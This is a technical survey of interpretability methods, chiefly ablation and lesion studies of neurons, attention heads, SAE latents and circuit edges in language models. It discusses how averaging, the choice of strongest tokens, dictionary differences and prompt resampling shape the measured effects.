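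Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found much smaller effects in a multilingual version of BERT. They defined a neuron as one of the 768 coordinates that represent a word at a given layer. They ranked the neurons by how much information they carry about a grammatical attribute, such as tense or gender, then set more and more of them to zero and checked whether the model still predicted the right word. In most set-ups, they could remove about 400 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the error rate. Removing the most informative neurons first, rather than the least informative, made no consistent difference.

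The test was too lenient to show that half the neurons in a layer do nothing. BERT learns to fill in hidden words, but Antverg and Belinkov did not hide any, so the model only had to reproduce a word that was already in its input. They also counted an error only when the top prediction changed, so a ceiling effect is likely.

A different intervention on the same neurons had a large effect. For the gender of Spanish words in layer 2, Antverg and Belinkov shifted each of 50 neurons towards its average value for the other gender, by up to eight times the gap between the two averages. The model then made errors on 49% of the words, compared with 1% when they set the same neurons to zero. In 37% of cases it produced the right word in the wrong gender, which never happened under zero ablation. Because the shift was so large, the 49% does not measure how much the model normally relies on these neurons.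 It does show that later layers respond to them, so the near-zero effect of ablation did not mean they were disconnected from the output.

### Recent lesion studies

Several newer studies take their methods from research on the brain. In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for parts of a language model that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of non-words, as neuroscientists do to locate the language areas of a person's brain. Ablating the 1% most selective coordinates did more damage than ablating the same number chosen at random. This is a stronger comparison than one between the most and least selective coordinates.

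*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also used random lesions. Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful fragments, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. The researchers trained two language models, OLMo and OLMoE, further on transcripts of each type, and ranked the models' components by how much they contributed to fitting the transcripts. In OLMo, the components were neurons or groups of neurons in the feed-forward layers. In OLMoE, they were experts, which are whole feed-forward networks that the model switches on for only some tokens.

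They then damaged the top 0.5% to 2% of components in the original models and gave them a text version of a clinical language test. The test is scored out of 100, and clinicians diagnose aphasia below 93.8. Targeted and random lesions both lowered the score, and larger lesions lowered it further, but targeted lesions lowered it more than random ones of the same size. The aphasia label is less well supported, because the intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, at most about one point above the clinical threshold, and a random lesion could also push them below it.

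The random lesions affect as many components as the targeted ones, but possibly in different layers. The published test scores also come from lesions that replaced the components' weights with random numbers. These components still send meaningless signals to the rest of the network, so the scores reflect both the loss of the original computation and the effect of added noise.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), a preprint on eleven models, gives an extreme example of small single-head effects. The researchers asked each model to tell the story of Cinderella, then asked again with one head at a time set to zero at every position. Llama-2-13B-chat gave the same answer, word for word, for 1,305 of its 1,600 heads (82%).

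The model wrote up to 180 tokens, always choosing the top-ranked token after a fixed penalty for repetition. An unchanged answer is impressive because a change to any one token would have shown up and would usually have altered everything after it. But like accuracy, the test can't detect changes that leave the top-ranked token the same.

Other models behaved very differently. Ablating a head left the Cinderella answer unchanged for only 1 of 336 heads in Qwen3.5-2B and 64 of 896 in Qwen3.5-9B. A changed answer may be just as good as the original, so these counts don't show that nearly every head in these models is important. They measure how easily a model's wording changes, and it changes easily in a model that often gives two equally good words nearly the same probability.

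The number of heads that could be removed without effect also depended on the prompt. The researchers had a classifier estimate how aphasic each answer was, and counted the heads whose removal left this estimate the same to within one part in a million. In Pythia-2.8B, 933 of the 1,024 heads (91%) met this criterion for the Cinderella prompt, but only 316 (31%) did when the model explained how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

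So many ties also make rankings unreliable. The researchers ranked the heads by how aphasic the answer became without each one, then combined them in that order until the joint lesion produced the type of aphasia they wanted. Heads with equal effects kept the order in which they appear in the model. For one target in Llama-2-7B-chat, this produced a set of 740 heads, more than 560 of them tied. Later pruning reduced the set to 276, but they acknowledge that the positions of the heads in large lesions partly reflect the order of the ties. Another team with identical measurements could select different heads if it broke ties at random.

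With 101 heads removed together, Llama-2-13B-chat produced a few broken phrases instead of the story. But the search had chosen each set of heads for its effect on one answer. When the researchers gave the models with Broca or Wernicke lesions other prompts, only 1 of 184 answers had the intended type of aphasia. More general damage did carry over. On short questions that test comprehension and repetition, models with a successful lesion got a median of 4 out of 15 right, compared with 8.5 for the same models intact. Averaging over many prompts would have captured this general damage from the start, but would not have supported the claim that particular heads produce a particular type of aphasia.

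### Breaking the average down

To find out whether a small average effect hides a large effect on a few inputs, one has to split the test set.

In *The Emergence of Number and Syntax Units in LSTM Language Models*, Lakretz and colleagues (2019) tested whether an LSTM gives a verb the same number as its subject, as in "the keys are". When another noun comes in between, as in "the keys near the door are", the model has to remember that the subject was plural and ignore the singular "door". Lakretz and colleagues removed one unit at a time and found a few that were crucial in these harder sentences, especially when the noun in between had a different number from the subject. Without one of these units, the model still did well on simpler sentences. One unit mattered for singular subjects and another for plural ones. Removing any of these crucial units would have had a small average effect on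 a test set in which most verbs directly follow their subjects.

A similar dispute arose over image classifiers. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos and colleagues (2018) ablated units that respond mainly to one class of image and found that overall accuracy depended on them no more than on less selective units. This cast doubt on the practice of studying individual units. Zhou and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They measured accuracy separately for each class and found that removing one unit could severely damage recognition of a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. Dalvi and colleagues cite both papers and present their own ablations as similar to those of Zhou and colleagues.

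The two results are compatible. Suppose a test set has 1,000 classes with 50 images each. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on one class by 30 percentage points and leaves the others alone, 15 images out of 50,000 change from right to wrong, and overall accuracy falls by 0.03 points. Morcos and colleagues were right that such a unit hardly matters for overall accuracy, but it does matter to someone who needs to recognise that class.

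Language models probably contain many neurons that matter only for rare inputs. Dalvi and colleagues found a neuron in their English–French model whose ten most activating words included nine names of months, and another that responded to "no", "nothing", "neither" and other negative words. Few sentences in a typical test set mention a month, so even if the first neuron were essential for translating months, ablating it would barely change the BLEU score for the whole set.

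Results can also be split by type of error. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set parts of weight matrices to zero in five models with about a billion parameters each, and had another model check the outputs for 21 symptoms of aphasia. They damaged large parts of a layer rather than single units. The share of answers with at least one symptom was similar after damage to a feed-forward block (59.4%) and to attention (56.8%), but the kinds of symptoms differed more. Feed-forward damage more often led to vague, formulaic or off-topic answers, and attention damage to problems with fluency and the form of words. Damage to early layers mostly caused problems with grammar and meaning.

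The mixtures of symptoms also differed considerably from those of people with aphasia. This is a reason for caution about Wang, Zheng and colleagues' interpretation, since a model can resemble one patient group more than another without closely resembling either. In a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, Roll and colleagues found no detectable symptoms after ablating components in a single layer. If a symptom checklist can't detect damage on that scale, a null result for one head on the same checklist would mean very little.

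Effects can also depend on how far training has progressed. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) identified heads that seemed to help a model work out the intended meaning of an ambiguous word. In a model with 14 million parameters, ablating these heads had a larger effect than ablating baseline heads. But one head in layer 3 was important early in training, and another in the same layer was important later. Averaging over all of training would make both look moderately important. In a model with 410 million parameters, the damage was distinguishable from the baseline mainly when measured in the first twelve layers, and almost never in the final ones.

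Splitting the data by class makes the measured effects noisier. With 50 images per class, every image that changes from right to wrong lowers that class's accuracy by 2 points, and the worst-affected of 1,000 classes will often look badly affected only because the unit happened to matter for three or four images. As with Huang's heads, the solution is to measure the effect again on images not used to pick the class. The problem does not arise if the category, such as sentences with a noun between subject and verb, was chosen in advance for independent reasons.

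### What a small average effect licenses

A small average effect limits how many inputs can have large effects only if the score cannot be negative. KL divergence meets this condition. If ablating a head gives an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats over a test set, at most 1% of the inputs can have a divergence of 1 nat or more, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 0.01. If the average is m, the share of inputs with an effect of at least t cannot exceed m/t, and the average effect within a category that makes up a share s of the test set cannot exceed m/s. With m = 0.01, a category that accounts for 2% of the inputs could still have an average divergence of 0.5 nats, which is a substantial change.

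A small average change in loss, accuracy or logit difference does not rule out large effects on individual inputs, because gains on some inputs can cancel losses on others. BLEU is harder still to interpret because it is calculated over a whole set of translations, not averaged from sentence scores. To rule out large effects, a researcher needs the average absolute change or the share of inputs on which the change exceeds some threshold.

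A unit with a small average absolute effect may still have a large effect at the rare positions where it is most active, or a role that other units take over when it is removed. This matters less for engineering a model than for explaining it. In Michel and colleagues' translation model, 88 encoder heads had no significant effect when removed individually. An engineer could drop any one of them and would have no reason to expect a noticeable loss of BLEU on similar news text. A researcher who wanted to know whether one of those heads helps to translate dates or negation would have to test it on sentences that contain them.

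## Studies that test a unit where it fires most strongly

To find the texts on which a neuron matters, researchers often run the model over a large body of text, record the neuron's activation at every token, and ablate the neuron only at the token, or the ten or twenty tokens, where its activation is highest. This method requires no prior guess about what the neuron does.

The practice of testing a unit where it fires most strongly comes from neuroscience, where researchers characterise a cell by the stimuli that activate it most strongly. It is also practical, because many neurons are close to zero at most tokens, and setting them to zero there changes almost nothing. Researchers usually work out what a neuron responds to by reading its strongest examples, so it is natural to test its effect on the same examples. But the measured effect applies to a few unusual tokens, and it tends to be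 much larger than the neuron's average effect, partly because of the method itself.

### Activation times gradient

Suppose a neuron has activation a at some token. Let g be the gradient of the score with respect to that activation, which is the rate at which the score rises as the activation rises and the rest of the input stays the same. If the score were a straight line in a, lowering the activation from a to 0 would lower the score by a times g:

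M(x) − M(x; u ← 0) ≈ a·g

This is a first-order approximation, so it ignores curvature. It takes little compute because one backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) uses it to rank all the neurons in a layer.

Averaging over many tokens gives

average effect ≈ average of a·g = ā·ḡ + cov(a, g)

where ā and ḡ are the average activation and the average gradient. The covariance is positive if the score tends to be more sensitive to the neuron at tokens where the neuron is more active.

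For example, suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 at one token in ten and 0 at the rest, and the gradient is 0.3 where the neuron is active and 0.05 elsewhere. The mean activation ā is then 0.4, the mean gradient ḡ is 0.075, and their product is 0.03. The average of a·g is a tenth of 4 × 0.3, or 0.12. The remaining 0.09 is the covariance of a and g, which accounts for three quarters of the average effect.

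A researcher who tested this neuron only where it is active would report an effect of 1.2, ten times the average. In this example the model is more sensitive to the neuron at those tokens, but the ratio isn't evidence of this, because it would be the same if the model were equally sensitive everywhere. With a gradient of 0.075 at every token, the effect would be 0.3 at an active token and 0.03 on average. Zeroing a neuron changes its activation by a, so the change is largest at the token with the highest activation. One has to divide the effect by a before comparing tokens to find out whether the model is also more sensitive there.

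### How large the covariance is

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, derived this split for SAE latents and measured both parts in four models. The tasks included naming a country's capital, subtracting two-digit numbers and the Mary and John task. They grouped the prompts by task, answer and length, calculated both parts at each position within each group, and summed each part over positions. Each estimate is for one latent on one task.

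| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of estimates | 46 | 230 | 457 | 23 |
| Covariance larger than product of means | 52% | 34% | 39% | 17% |
| Covariance reverses the sign of the effect | 26% | 17% | 18% | 4% |

The covariance counts as larger if its absolute value is larger. In the Gemma models, multiplying the average activation by the average gradient gives the wrong direction of the effect for more than one latent in six.

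Guo and colleagues explain the large covariances by how rarely latents are active. At a single position, the size of the covariance relative to the product of the means is

|cov(a, g)| / |ā·ḡ| = |r| × CV(a) × CV(g)

where r is the correlation between activation and gradient, and CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean. If a unit has the same activation whenever it is active and is active at a share p of tokens, CV(a) is √((1 − p)/p). That is 3 for a unit active at one token in ten, and about 10 for one active at one in a hundred. For the rarer unit, even a correlation of 0.1 would make the two terms equal if CV(g) were 1.

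The percentages are best treated as approximate, because the groups had at most eleven prompts each and only 115 of the 743 covariances that Guo and colleagues could test were significantly different from zero. The result also depends on how the latents are chosen. Those in the table came from a statistical test of association with the answer. When Guo and colleagues instead chose the latents with the largest regression coefficients among those active at the last token of at least 10% of prompts, the covariance was the larger term for only 3% to 4% of latents in the Gemma models. They attribute the difference to the selection rule. Judging by the formula, the rule probably matters because it excludes latents that are rarely active at the last token.

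Even so, the covariance seems to be real in aggregate. Guo and colleagues predicted the effect of individual ablations both with the prompt's own gradient and with the average gradient for its group. The prompt's own gradient gave more accurate predictions in all four models. In GPT-2, it reduced the average error from 0.054 to 0.026 standard deviations of the answer's log-probability.

Under mean ablation, the push is a − r instead of a, where r is now the replacement value. The average effect is then approximately (ā − r)·ḡ + cov(a, g). If r equals the average activation over the tested tokens, the first term is zero, leaving only the covariance. Guo and colleagues calculated r over the whole task instead of within each group, so their first term was not zero. The covariance was still the larger term in 22% to 52% of cases, depending on the model.

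All of this relies on the first-order approximation, which should be least accurate at the strongest token, where it extrapolates furthest. Guo and colleagues tested this by pushing the residual stream along a latent's direction instead of ablating the latent. When the push equaled the latent's highest activation, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for 4% to 24% of the latents from the association test, depending on the model. At five times that size, the share was 65% to 74%. The approximation is therefore usually good enough to explain why effects at the strongest token are large, but it cannot replace ablation.

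### A different text, a different strongest token

The token on which a unit fires most strongly depends on the text searched. If a researcher makes a random sample of text ten times as large, the highest activation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the larger sample, so there is a 90% chance that it falls in the added text. The strongest token will therefore usually change, but this matters only if the new token is unlike the old one.

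The table shows how changing the token can affect the result for an invented neuron that responds to month names. The effect is the first-order estimate, a·g, in nats.

| Size of the text | Strongest token | Activation | Gradient | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million tokens | "August" in a news story | 5.0 | 0.080 | 0.40 |
| 10 million tokens | "Aug" in a server log | 6.0 | 0.005 | 0.03 |
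| 100 million tokens | "August" in a list of births and deaths | 6.5 | 0.100 | 0.65 |

As the researcher adds text, the highest activation can only rise, but the effect of removing the neuron can rise or fall. In the server log, the fixed format already makes the next token nearly certain, so removing the neuron changes little. Three teams that used these three texts could report that the neuron is fairly important, unimportant or very important, although they studied the same neuron in the same model with the same method.

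Taking the top 20 tokens instead of one makes the figure steadier, but only if the 20 are reasonably varied. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron whose top 20 were not. The neuron is in a small model from Pythia, a family of language models trained on a large public collection of text called the Pile. In 300 million tokens of the Pile, it responded to many unrelated phrases, such as "prime factors". But in a different part of the Pile with 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). An ablation averaged over those 20 examples would mostly measure how well the model completes a few German words.

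The type of text matters as well as the amount. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched four datasets for the sentences that most strongly activated the same neurons: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages used for question answering, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. Each neuron was one of the 768 coordinates of the vector that represents a sentence in BERT's last layer. On Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of song titles. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they had characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

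Bolukbasi and colleagues then checked how common this was. Two people looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained a neuron's top sentences or random ones. For 25 randomly chosen neurons, both people saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of the random sets. However, a neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Random directions in BERT's activation space seemed just as meaningful as neurons, with patterns in 82% of the sets.

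The study is about how researchers interpret neurons, not about ablation effects. But its results imply that ablating neuron 221 on the sentences where it fires most strongly would test it on questions about songs in one dataset and statements about history in another, and there is no reason to expect the same effect in both.

The problem may be less serious for neurons with a simple function. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one particular next token, and argues that they should behave more consistently than the neurons in BERT. The top prompts for each neuron also came from at least two different parts of the Pile. This is somewhat reassuring, but two sources are not many, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of context.

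### Choosing by activation and choosing by effect

Some researchers look for the inputs on which removing a unit has the largest effect, instead of those on which the unit is most active. They are therefore using the measured effect to choose which inputs to measure it on.

Suppose a neuron has no consistent role, and ablating it changes the score by a random amount that varies between inputs, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the largest of 100 will be about 0.25 nats, and the largest of 10,000 about 0.39. Each is the true effect on its input, and rerunning the ablation on that input will give the same number, but the expected effect on a new input is zero. Reporting the largest effect as the neuron's importance therefore exaggerates how important the neuron is, and the exaggeration grows with the number of inputs searched.

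Choosing the input by activation avoids this particular bias because the choice doesn't depend on the model's output. If activation and effect are unrelated, the expected effect at the strongest token is still zero. This holds only for scores that can be positive or negative. KL divergence is never negative, so the larger change from ablating the neuron at its strongest token will normally produce a larger score even if the neuron has no consistent role.

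A high activation is also not a reliable sign of a large effect. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes a sentence about the language commonly spoken in Turkey. Zeroing one latent raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403. Zeroing another changed the residual stream about four times as much but raised the probability only to 0.353. They chose this example after the main analysis to illustrate the point, so it does not show how often this happens.

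*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* selects twelve neurons for each question, six with the largest measured effects and six more with the largest values of a·g. Both criteria depend on the neurons' effects on the prompt used for the search, so those effects will tend to overstate the neurons' effects elsewhere. To address this, the study chooses the neurons on a single prompt and fixes the list before testing them on rephrasings and other questions. A researcher who searches for the most affected inputs can similarly describe what those inputs have in common, then measure the effect on new inputs that fit the description.

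### Three well-known neurons

In GPT-2 Large, neuron 892 of layer 31 promotes the word "an". Researchers found it using activation patching instead of ablation. They started with a prompt about picking fruit from an apple tree, for which the model gave "an" a probability of 64%. They then changed "apple" to "lemon" so that the model predicted "a". Copying the neuron's activation from the apple prompt into the lemon prompt restored 50% of the original difference between the logits of "an" and "a". Copying the output of the entire MLP layer restored 49%.

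The 50% comes from a single prompt, which the researchers chose after struggling to find any for which a GPT-2 model's top prediction was "an". Their evidence from other text is about the neuron's activation. Its strongest activations come just before "an", and across about 10 million tokens, the model's top prediction was "an" more often at higher activations and always at the highest.

This makes it very likely that neuron 892 has something to do with "an", but it doesn't show how much the model would lose without it at those tokens. The loss might be small, because some other neurons also promote "an", though less strongly, and they might keep it as the top prediction where the model is very confident. Ablating neuron 892 would then have no effect on accuracy at the tokens where it is most active.

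Gurnee and colleagues chose their test text by language instead of by activation. They trained simple classifiers, each using only one neuron, to tell French from other languages in European Parliament proceedings. They then set the classifier's neuron to zero at every token and compared the loss on French text with the loss on other text.

In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters and about 12,000 neurons, ablating the French neuron raised the loss on French sequences by 8%. In the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000 neurons, ablating a single neuron raised it by 0.2%. The loss on other text barely changed. The 8% is an average over whole French sequences, including tokens where the neuron may be only moderately active, so it represents the neuron's role in French better than a test at its strongest token would. On a general test set with 1% French text, the rise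 would be about 0.08% if the model's loss were similar in all languages.

Gurnee and colleagues are careful about calling this a French neuron. It also responds to French names in non-French text, and they point out that it is very hard to rule out other, rarer uses. In another case, neurons that seemed to detect athletes in particular sports turned out to respond to words about those sports in general. Researchers who tested such a neuron only on athletes' names would miss part of what it does.

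Radford and colleagues (2017) found a "sentiment neuron" in a text-generating model, whose activation correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative, according to *BARTSmiles* (2022), a paper on models of molecules. Donnelly and Roegiest re-examined the neuron in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019). The correlation shows that one can read sentiment from the neuron, but not that the model depends on the neuron. If other neurons carry the same information, removing this one might do little harm even on the most emotional reviews.

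None of these cases shows how much a neuron's effect differs between the tokens where it fires most strongly and ordinary tokens. A direct test would ablate the same neurons at both kinds of token. No study of neurons in language models seems to have done this, although a small one would be easy to overlook. The most detailed evidence on how the choice of token affects ablation results comes from SAE latents.

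### Noël's experiment with six dictionaries

A latent's activation depends on the dictionary, the set of latents that one sparse autoencoder has learned. What looks like the same latent in two dictionaries for the same model can fire most strongly at different points in the text. If a researcher ablates each latent at its own strongest token, the two measurements come from different parts of the text, and any difference between them may be due to the text rather than the dictionaries.

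To measure how much this matters, Noël needed latents that correspond across autoencoders. Autoencoders that start from different random numbers tend to learn different latents, so Noël started six from the same numbers and changed one training choice each time, such as the learning rate, the order of the training text or the number of latents active at once. Latent 1 in one autoencoder therefore starts from the same values as latent 1 in the other five. Noël trained one set of six for Gemma-2-2B and another for Gemma-3-1B, ablated latents by subtracting their contribution from the residual stream at one token, and measured the effect with KL divergence.

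On a test text of 384 sequences with 512 tokens each, two dictionaries had the same strongest token for only 13.9% of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% in Gemma-3-1B. For Gemma-2-2B, random choices among the tokens where each latent was active would have agreed 3.5% of the time. As the test text grew from 96 to 1,536 sequences, agreement fell from 18.1% to 10.0% in Gemma-2-2B and from 13.6% to 9.4% in Gemma-3-1B, as one would expect if a larger text offers more candidates for the strongest token.

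Noël found this disagreement in his own small dictionaries and also among six that Google had released for Gemma-2-2B. He matched latents by the similarity of their directions, and the best pair of Google dictionaries agreed on the strongest token for 48% of them. Even among latents with almost identical directions, agreement was only 60.2%.

Noël then measured the same latents in two ways, first ablating each latent at the tokens where it fired most strongly in each dictionary. The second method used the same tokens for all six dictionaries, chosen so that the latent was active in every one. The quantity of interest is the share of the variance that arises because some latents have larger effects in some dictionaries than in others. Readers would normally take this as a sign that the dictionaries disagree about which latents matter.

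With separate tokens, this share was 7.6% for the 93 latents in Gemma-2-2B and 11.9% for the 53 in Gemma-3-1B. With common tokens, it fell to 0.0% and 2.4%. The estimate can come out negative by chance, and Noël sets negative values to zero, so the 0.0% means only that any remaining disagreement between the dictionaries was too small to detect.

Noël chose common tokens where even the lowest of the six activations was high, which may itself have made the dictionaries agree. To check this, Noël tried a second rule, which started from all the tokens that any dictionary ranked highly and dropped those where the latent was inactive in at least one dictionary. The share was again 0.0% in Gemma-2-2B, but rose from 2.4% to 6.3% in Gemma-3-1B. The choice of token therefore seems to explain nearly all of the apparent disagreement in Gemma-2-2B and perhaps half of it in Gemma-3-1B.

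Noël also attributes 67.4% of the variance to differences between tokens for the same latent in the same dictionary. This figure is less secure than the others because it comes from an early run on Gemma-2-2B, with only 96 sequences and separate tokens for each dictionary, and Noël's later results replace that analysis. It also includes all the variation that the other terms left unexplained. The figure supports the conclusion that the token matters a great deal, but not that it accounts for two thirds of the variance in general.

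Noël could not explain why some tokens matter more than others. A token's place in the sequence, the latent's activation there and the rank of that activation together explained only 0.5% of the differences. This result can still fit the formula a·g, in which the effect grows with the activation, because Noël compared only the top few tokens for each latent, where the activations are probably fairly similar. Most of the variation would then have to come from the gradient, and a latent's second-strongest token could easily have a much larger or smaller effect than its strongest.

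### Dividing by the size of the push

Dividing each effect by the length of the change in the residual stream can adjust for the larger pushes that the strongest tokens get, but this adjustment reversed the conclusion in one of Noël's comparisons. Noël compared the effects of the rarest tenth of latents in a trained dictionary with those of about equally rare latents in an untrained one. By raw KL divergence, the typical effect in the trained dictionary was 0.68 times that in the untrained one (95% interval 0.46 to 0.96). After the division, it was 1.69 times as large (1.17 to 2.50).

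Both results are statistically significant and use the same 40 trained and 35 untrained latents. They can both be right because the rescaled effect measures how sensitive the model is to a perturbation of a given size, not how much it relies on the latent.

### Limits of the experiment

Noël's study is a preprint by a single author on two small models from one family. Its autoencoders were trained on 12 million tokens, compared with billions for Google's. The comparison with common tokens covers only latents that were active in all six dictionaries at the same tokens, which excludes 45% of those tested in Gemma-2-2B and 65% in Gemma-3-1B. The excluded latents tend to be those whose strongest token varies most across dictionaries, so the choice of token may have a larger effect for latents in general than in this comparison.

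An earlier version of the study measured the dictionaries at separate tokens throughout and concluded that causal importance is not a property of the latent. Noël withdrew that conclusion after measuring all the dictionaries at the same tokens. Several other effects that were significant on 96 sequences disappeared on 384, and Noël advises treating any result from a single body of text as provisional.

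### What carries over to neurons

A neuron's activation depends only on the model and the text. If two teams run the same model on the same text, split into the same sequences, they will find that each neuron fires most strongly on the same token, apart from rounding differences. The disagreement between Noël's dictionaries therefore has no direct counterpart for neurons. But teams may use different texts, and so find different strongest tokens. Noël's results suggest that changing the token alone could make the same neuron's ablation effect quite different, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

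Teams also need to agree on whether to include the first token and how to define "strongest". The first token of a sequence often produces extreme values, so it may be the strongest token for many neurons unless the researcher excludes it. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a neuron's activation never falls far below zero, so the strongest token is the one with the highest value. In many newer models, including Gemma and Llama, the activation is a product of two numbers and can be strongly negative, so the token with the largest absolute value may not be the one with the highest value.

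A neuron's effect at its strongest token also says little about how much it contributes overall. Suppose a researcher sorts tokens by a neuron's activation and samples from three bands:

| Band | Share of tokens | Mean effect (nats) | Contribution to the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest activations | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Moderate activations | 0.9% | 0.1 | 0.0009 |
| All other tokens | 99% | 0.001 | 0.00099 |

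The effect in the top band is 500 times that in the bottom band, but the top band contributes only about a fifth of the total of 0.0024 nats. Testing only the strongest tokens would therefore leave out about four fifths of the total, while averaging over all tokens would hide the fact that the neuron can change a prediction considerably. Sampling from several bands takes more runs of the model, but it measures both the effect on the strongest tokens and the overall average in the same experiment, and another team can check each band separately.

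### The strongest input for an attention head

An attention head has no single activation, because its output at each position is a vector. If o is this vector and G is the gradient of the score with respect to it, the first-order effect of zeroing the head is

effect ≈ o·G = ‖o‖ × ‖G‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Unlike a neuron, a head can write in a different direction at every position, and a long output has no first-order effect if it is at right angles to the gradient.

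Researchers could define a head's strongest input in several ways:

- By the length of its output. This is the size of the push under zero ablation, so it is the closest counterpart to a neuron's activation.
- By the distance between its output and its average output. This is the size of the push under mean ablation. A head that adds the same long vector everywhere is always strong by the first definition and never by this one.
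- By its largest attention weight. This is easy to read, but a head's weights always sum to one, so there is no value that means the head is off. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.2 contributes less than a weight of 0.3 on a vector of length 2.
- By how much its output directly raises the logit of some token. This picks inputs on which the head matters for that token, but it comes close to choosing by effect, with the bias that this brings.

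Different definitions of where a head is "most active" can select different inputs, so two papers' measurements of its effect there are comparable only if both use the same definition.

There is some evidence that a head's effect depends on whether it is active. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* pairs heads with neurons that promote a particular next token. In all the model variants tested, ablating a head lowered the probability of its neuron's token more on prompts where the head was active than on prompts where it was not. We would expect this from size alone, because ablating an active head makes a larger change to the input of later layers. Showing that later layers are also more sensitive to the head on those prompts would require comparing changes of equal size.

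## Experiments that change the prompts and keep the unit fixed

Suppose a researcher ablates the same head on two sets of prompts, with the same model, replacement value and score, and gets two different averages. The head may matter more on one kind of prompt, or the averages may differ only because each comes from a small sample.

For a given replacement value, the effect on a single prompt is exact, so sampling error arises only when the average over n prompts is used to estimate the average over all prompts of that kind. The standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the effect across prompts. Distinguishing real variation from sampling error therefore requires the effect on each prompt, not just the averages.

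Suppose a head has an average effect of 0.40 in one template and 0.25 in another, and the standard deviation across prompts, s, is 0.5 in both. With 25 prompts per template, the standard error of the difference is 0.5 × √(2/25), or 0.14, so chance could easily produce a gap of 0.15. With 400 prompts per template, the standard error is 0.035, and the same gap would be strong evidence that the head's effect depends on the template. Estimating how much the effect varies between templates in general also requires many templates, since two provide only one comparison.

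### New samples of the same kind of prompt

Much of the evidence on changing prompts concerns edges rather than heads or neurons. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to a later component. Ablating an edge changes that output only for the later component. Researchers often use edges to find a circuit, a small part of the model that can do a task almost as well as the whole model. They usually keep the edges with the largest average effects.

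Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts from the Mary and John task and from a task where the model has to name a later year than the one in the prompt. To measure an edge's effect, they replaced what passed along it with its value on an altered version of the prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean (a coefficient of variation of 0.5).

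They conclude that an edge's effect is a volatile random variable, not a fixed property of the edge. The variation is real, because exact effects contain no estimation error. But a coefficient of variation of 0.5 is not large enough to make an average unreliable. With 100 prompts, the standard error would be 5% of the mean. If the effects were normally distributed, about 98% of them would have the same sign as the mean.

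Exact measurement is too slow for most studies, so they use first-order estimates from gradients. With these estimates, the coefficient of variation often exceeded 1. Méloux and colleagues attribute the increase to noise from the approximation. However, the estimates generally had a lower mean and a lower standard deviation than the exact effects, so the coefficient rose because the mean shrank proportionally more than the standard deviation. Using more prompts would not correct an average that is systematically too small. Comparing the estimated and exact effects on each prompt would show how much of the error is random.

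To find out how this variability affects circuits, Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many versions of the data. They also added a subject–verb agreement task and two more models, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. Across 100 bootstrap datasets, each drawn from the original prompts with replacement, the average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.561. It was 0.790 for new datasets from the same source and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts.

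Oddly, resampling the original prompts changed the circuits more than paraphrasing them did. The averages cover different tasks, since Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, and this may partly explain the difference. It does not explain the 0.790, because a new dataset of the same size should vary at least as much as a resampled one. These figures are therefore weak evidence that wording matters less than sampling.

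The Jaccard index can also be low when no edge's effect has changed much. In the instruction-tuned Llama, one of the settings produced a circuit of only seven edges for the Mary and John task. Two seven-edge circuits that share five edges have nine distinct edges between them, so their index is 5/9, or 0.56. A tiny change in average effects can replace one edge near the cutoff with another. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a few borderline edges could explain some of their results. They tentatively propose an average index above 0.8, over at least 100 bootstrap datasets, as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. A list of average effects with standard errors would be more informative to someone studying a particular edge.

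Some of the instability comes from the approximation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) compares two ways of estimating an edge's effect from gradients. Both move the input in small steps from the altered prompt to the original. The older method, integrated gradients, multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation. The paper's method instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the activation during that step.

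The two methods give different results when an activation changes unevenly. Suppose it rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the steps, where the gradient is 2, and then stays at 1, where the gradient is 0. The score rises by 2, which matches the new method's result. The older method multiplies the total change in activation (1) by the average gradient (1) and gives 1.

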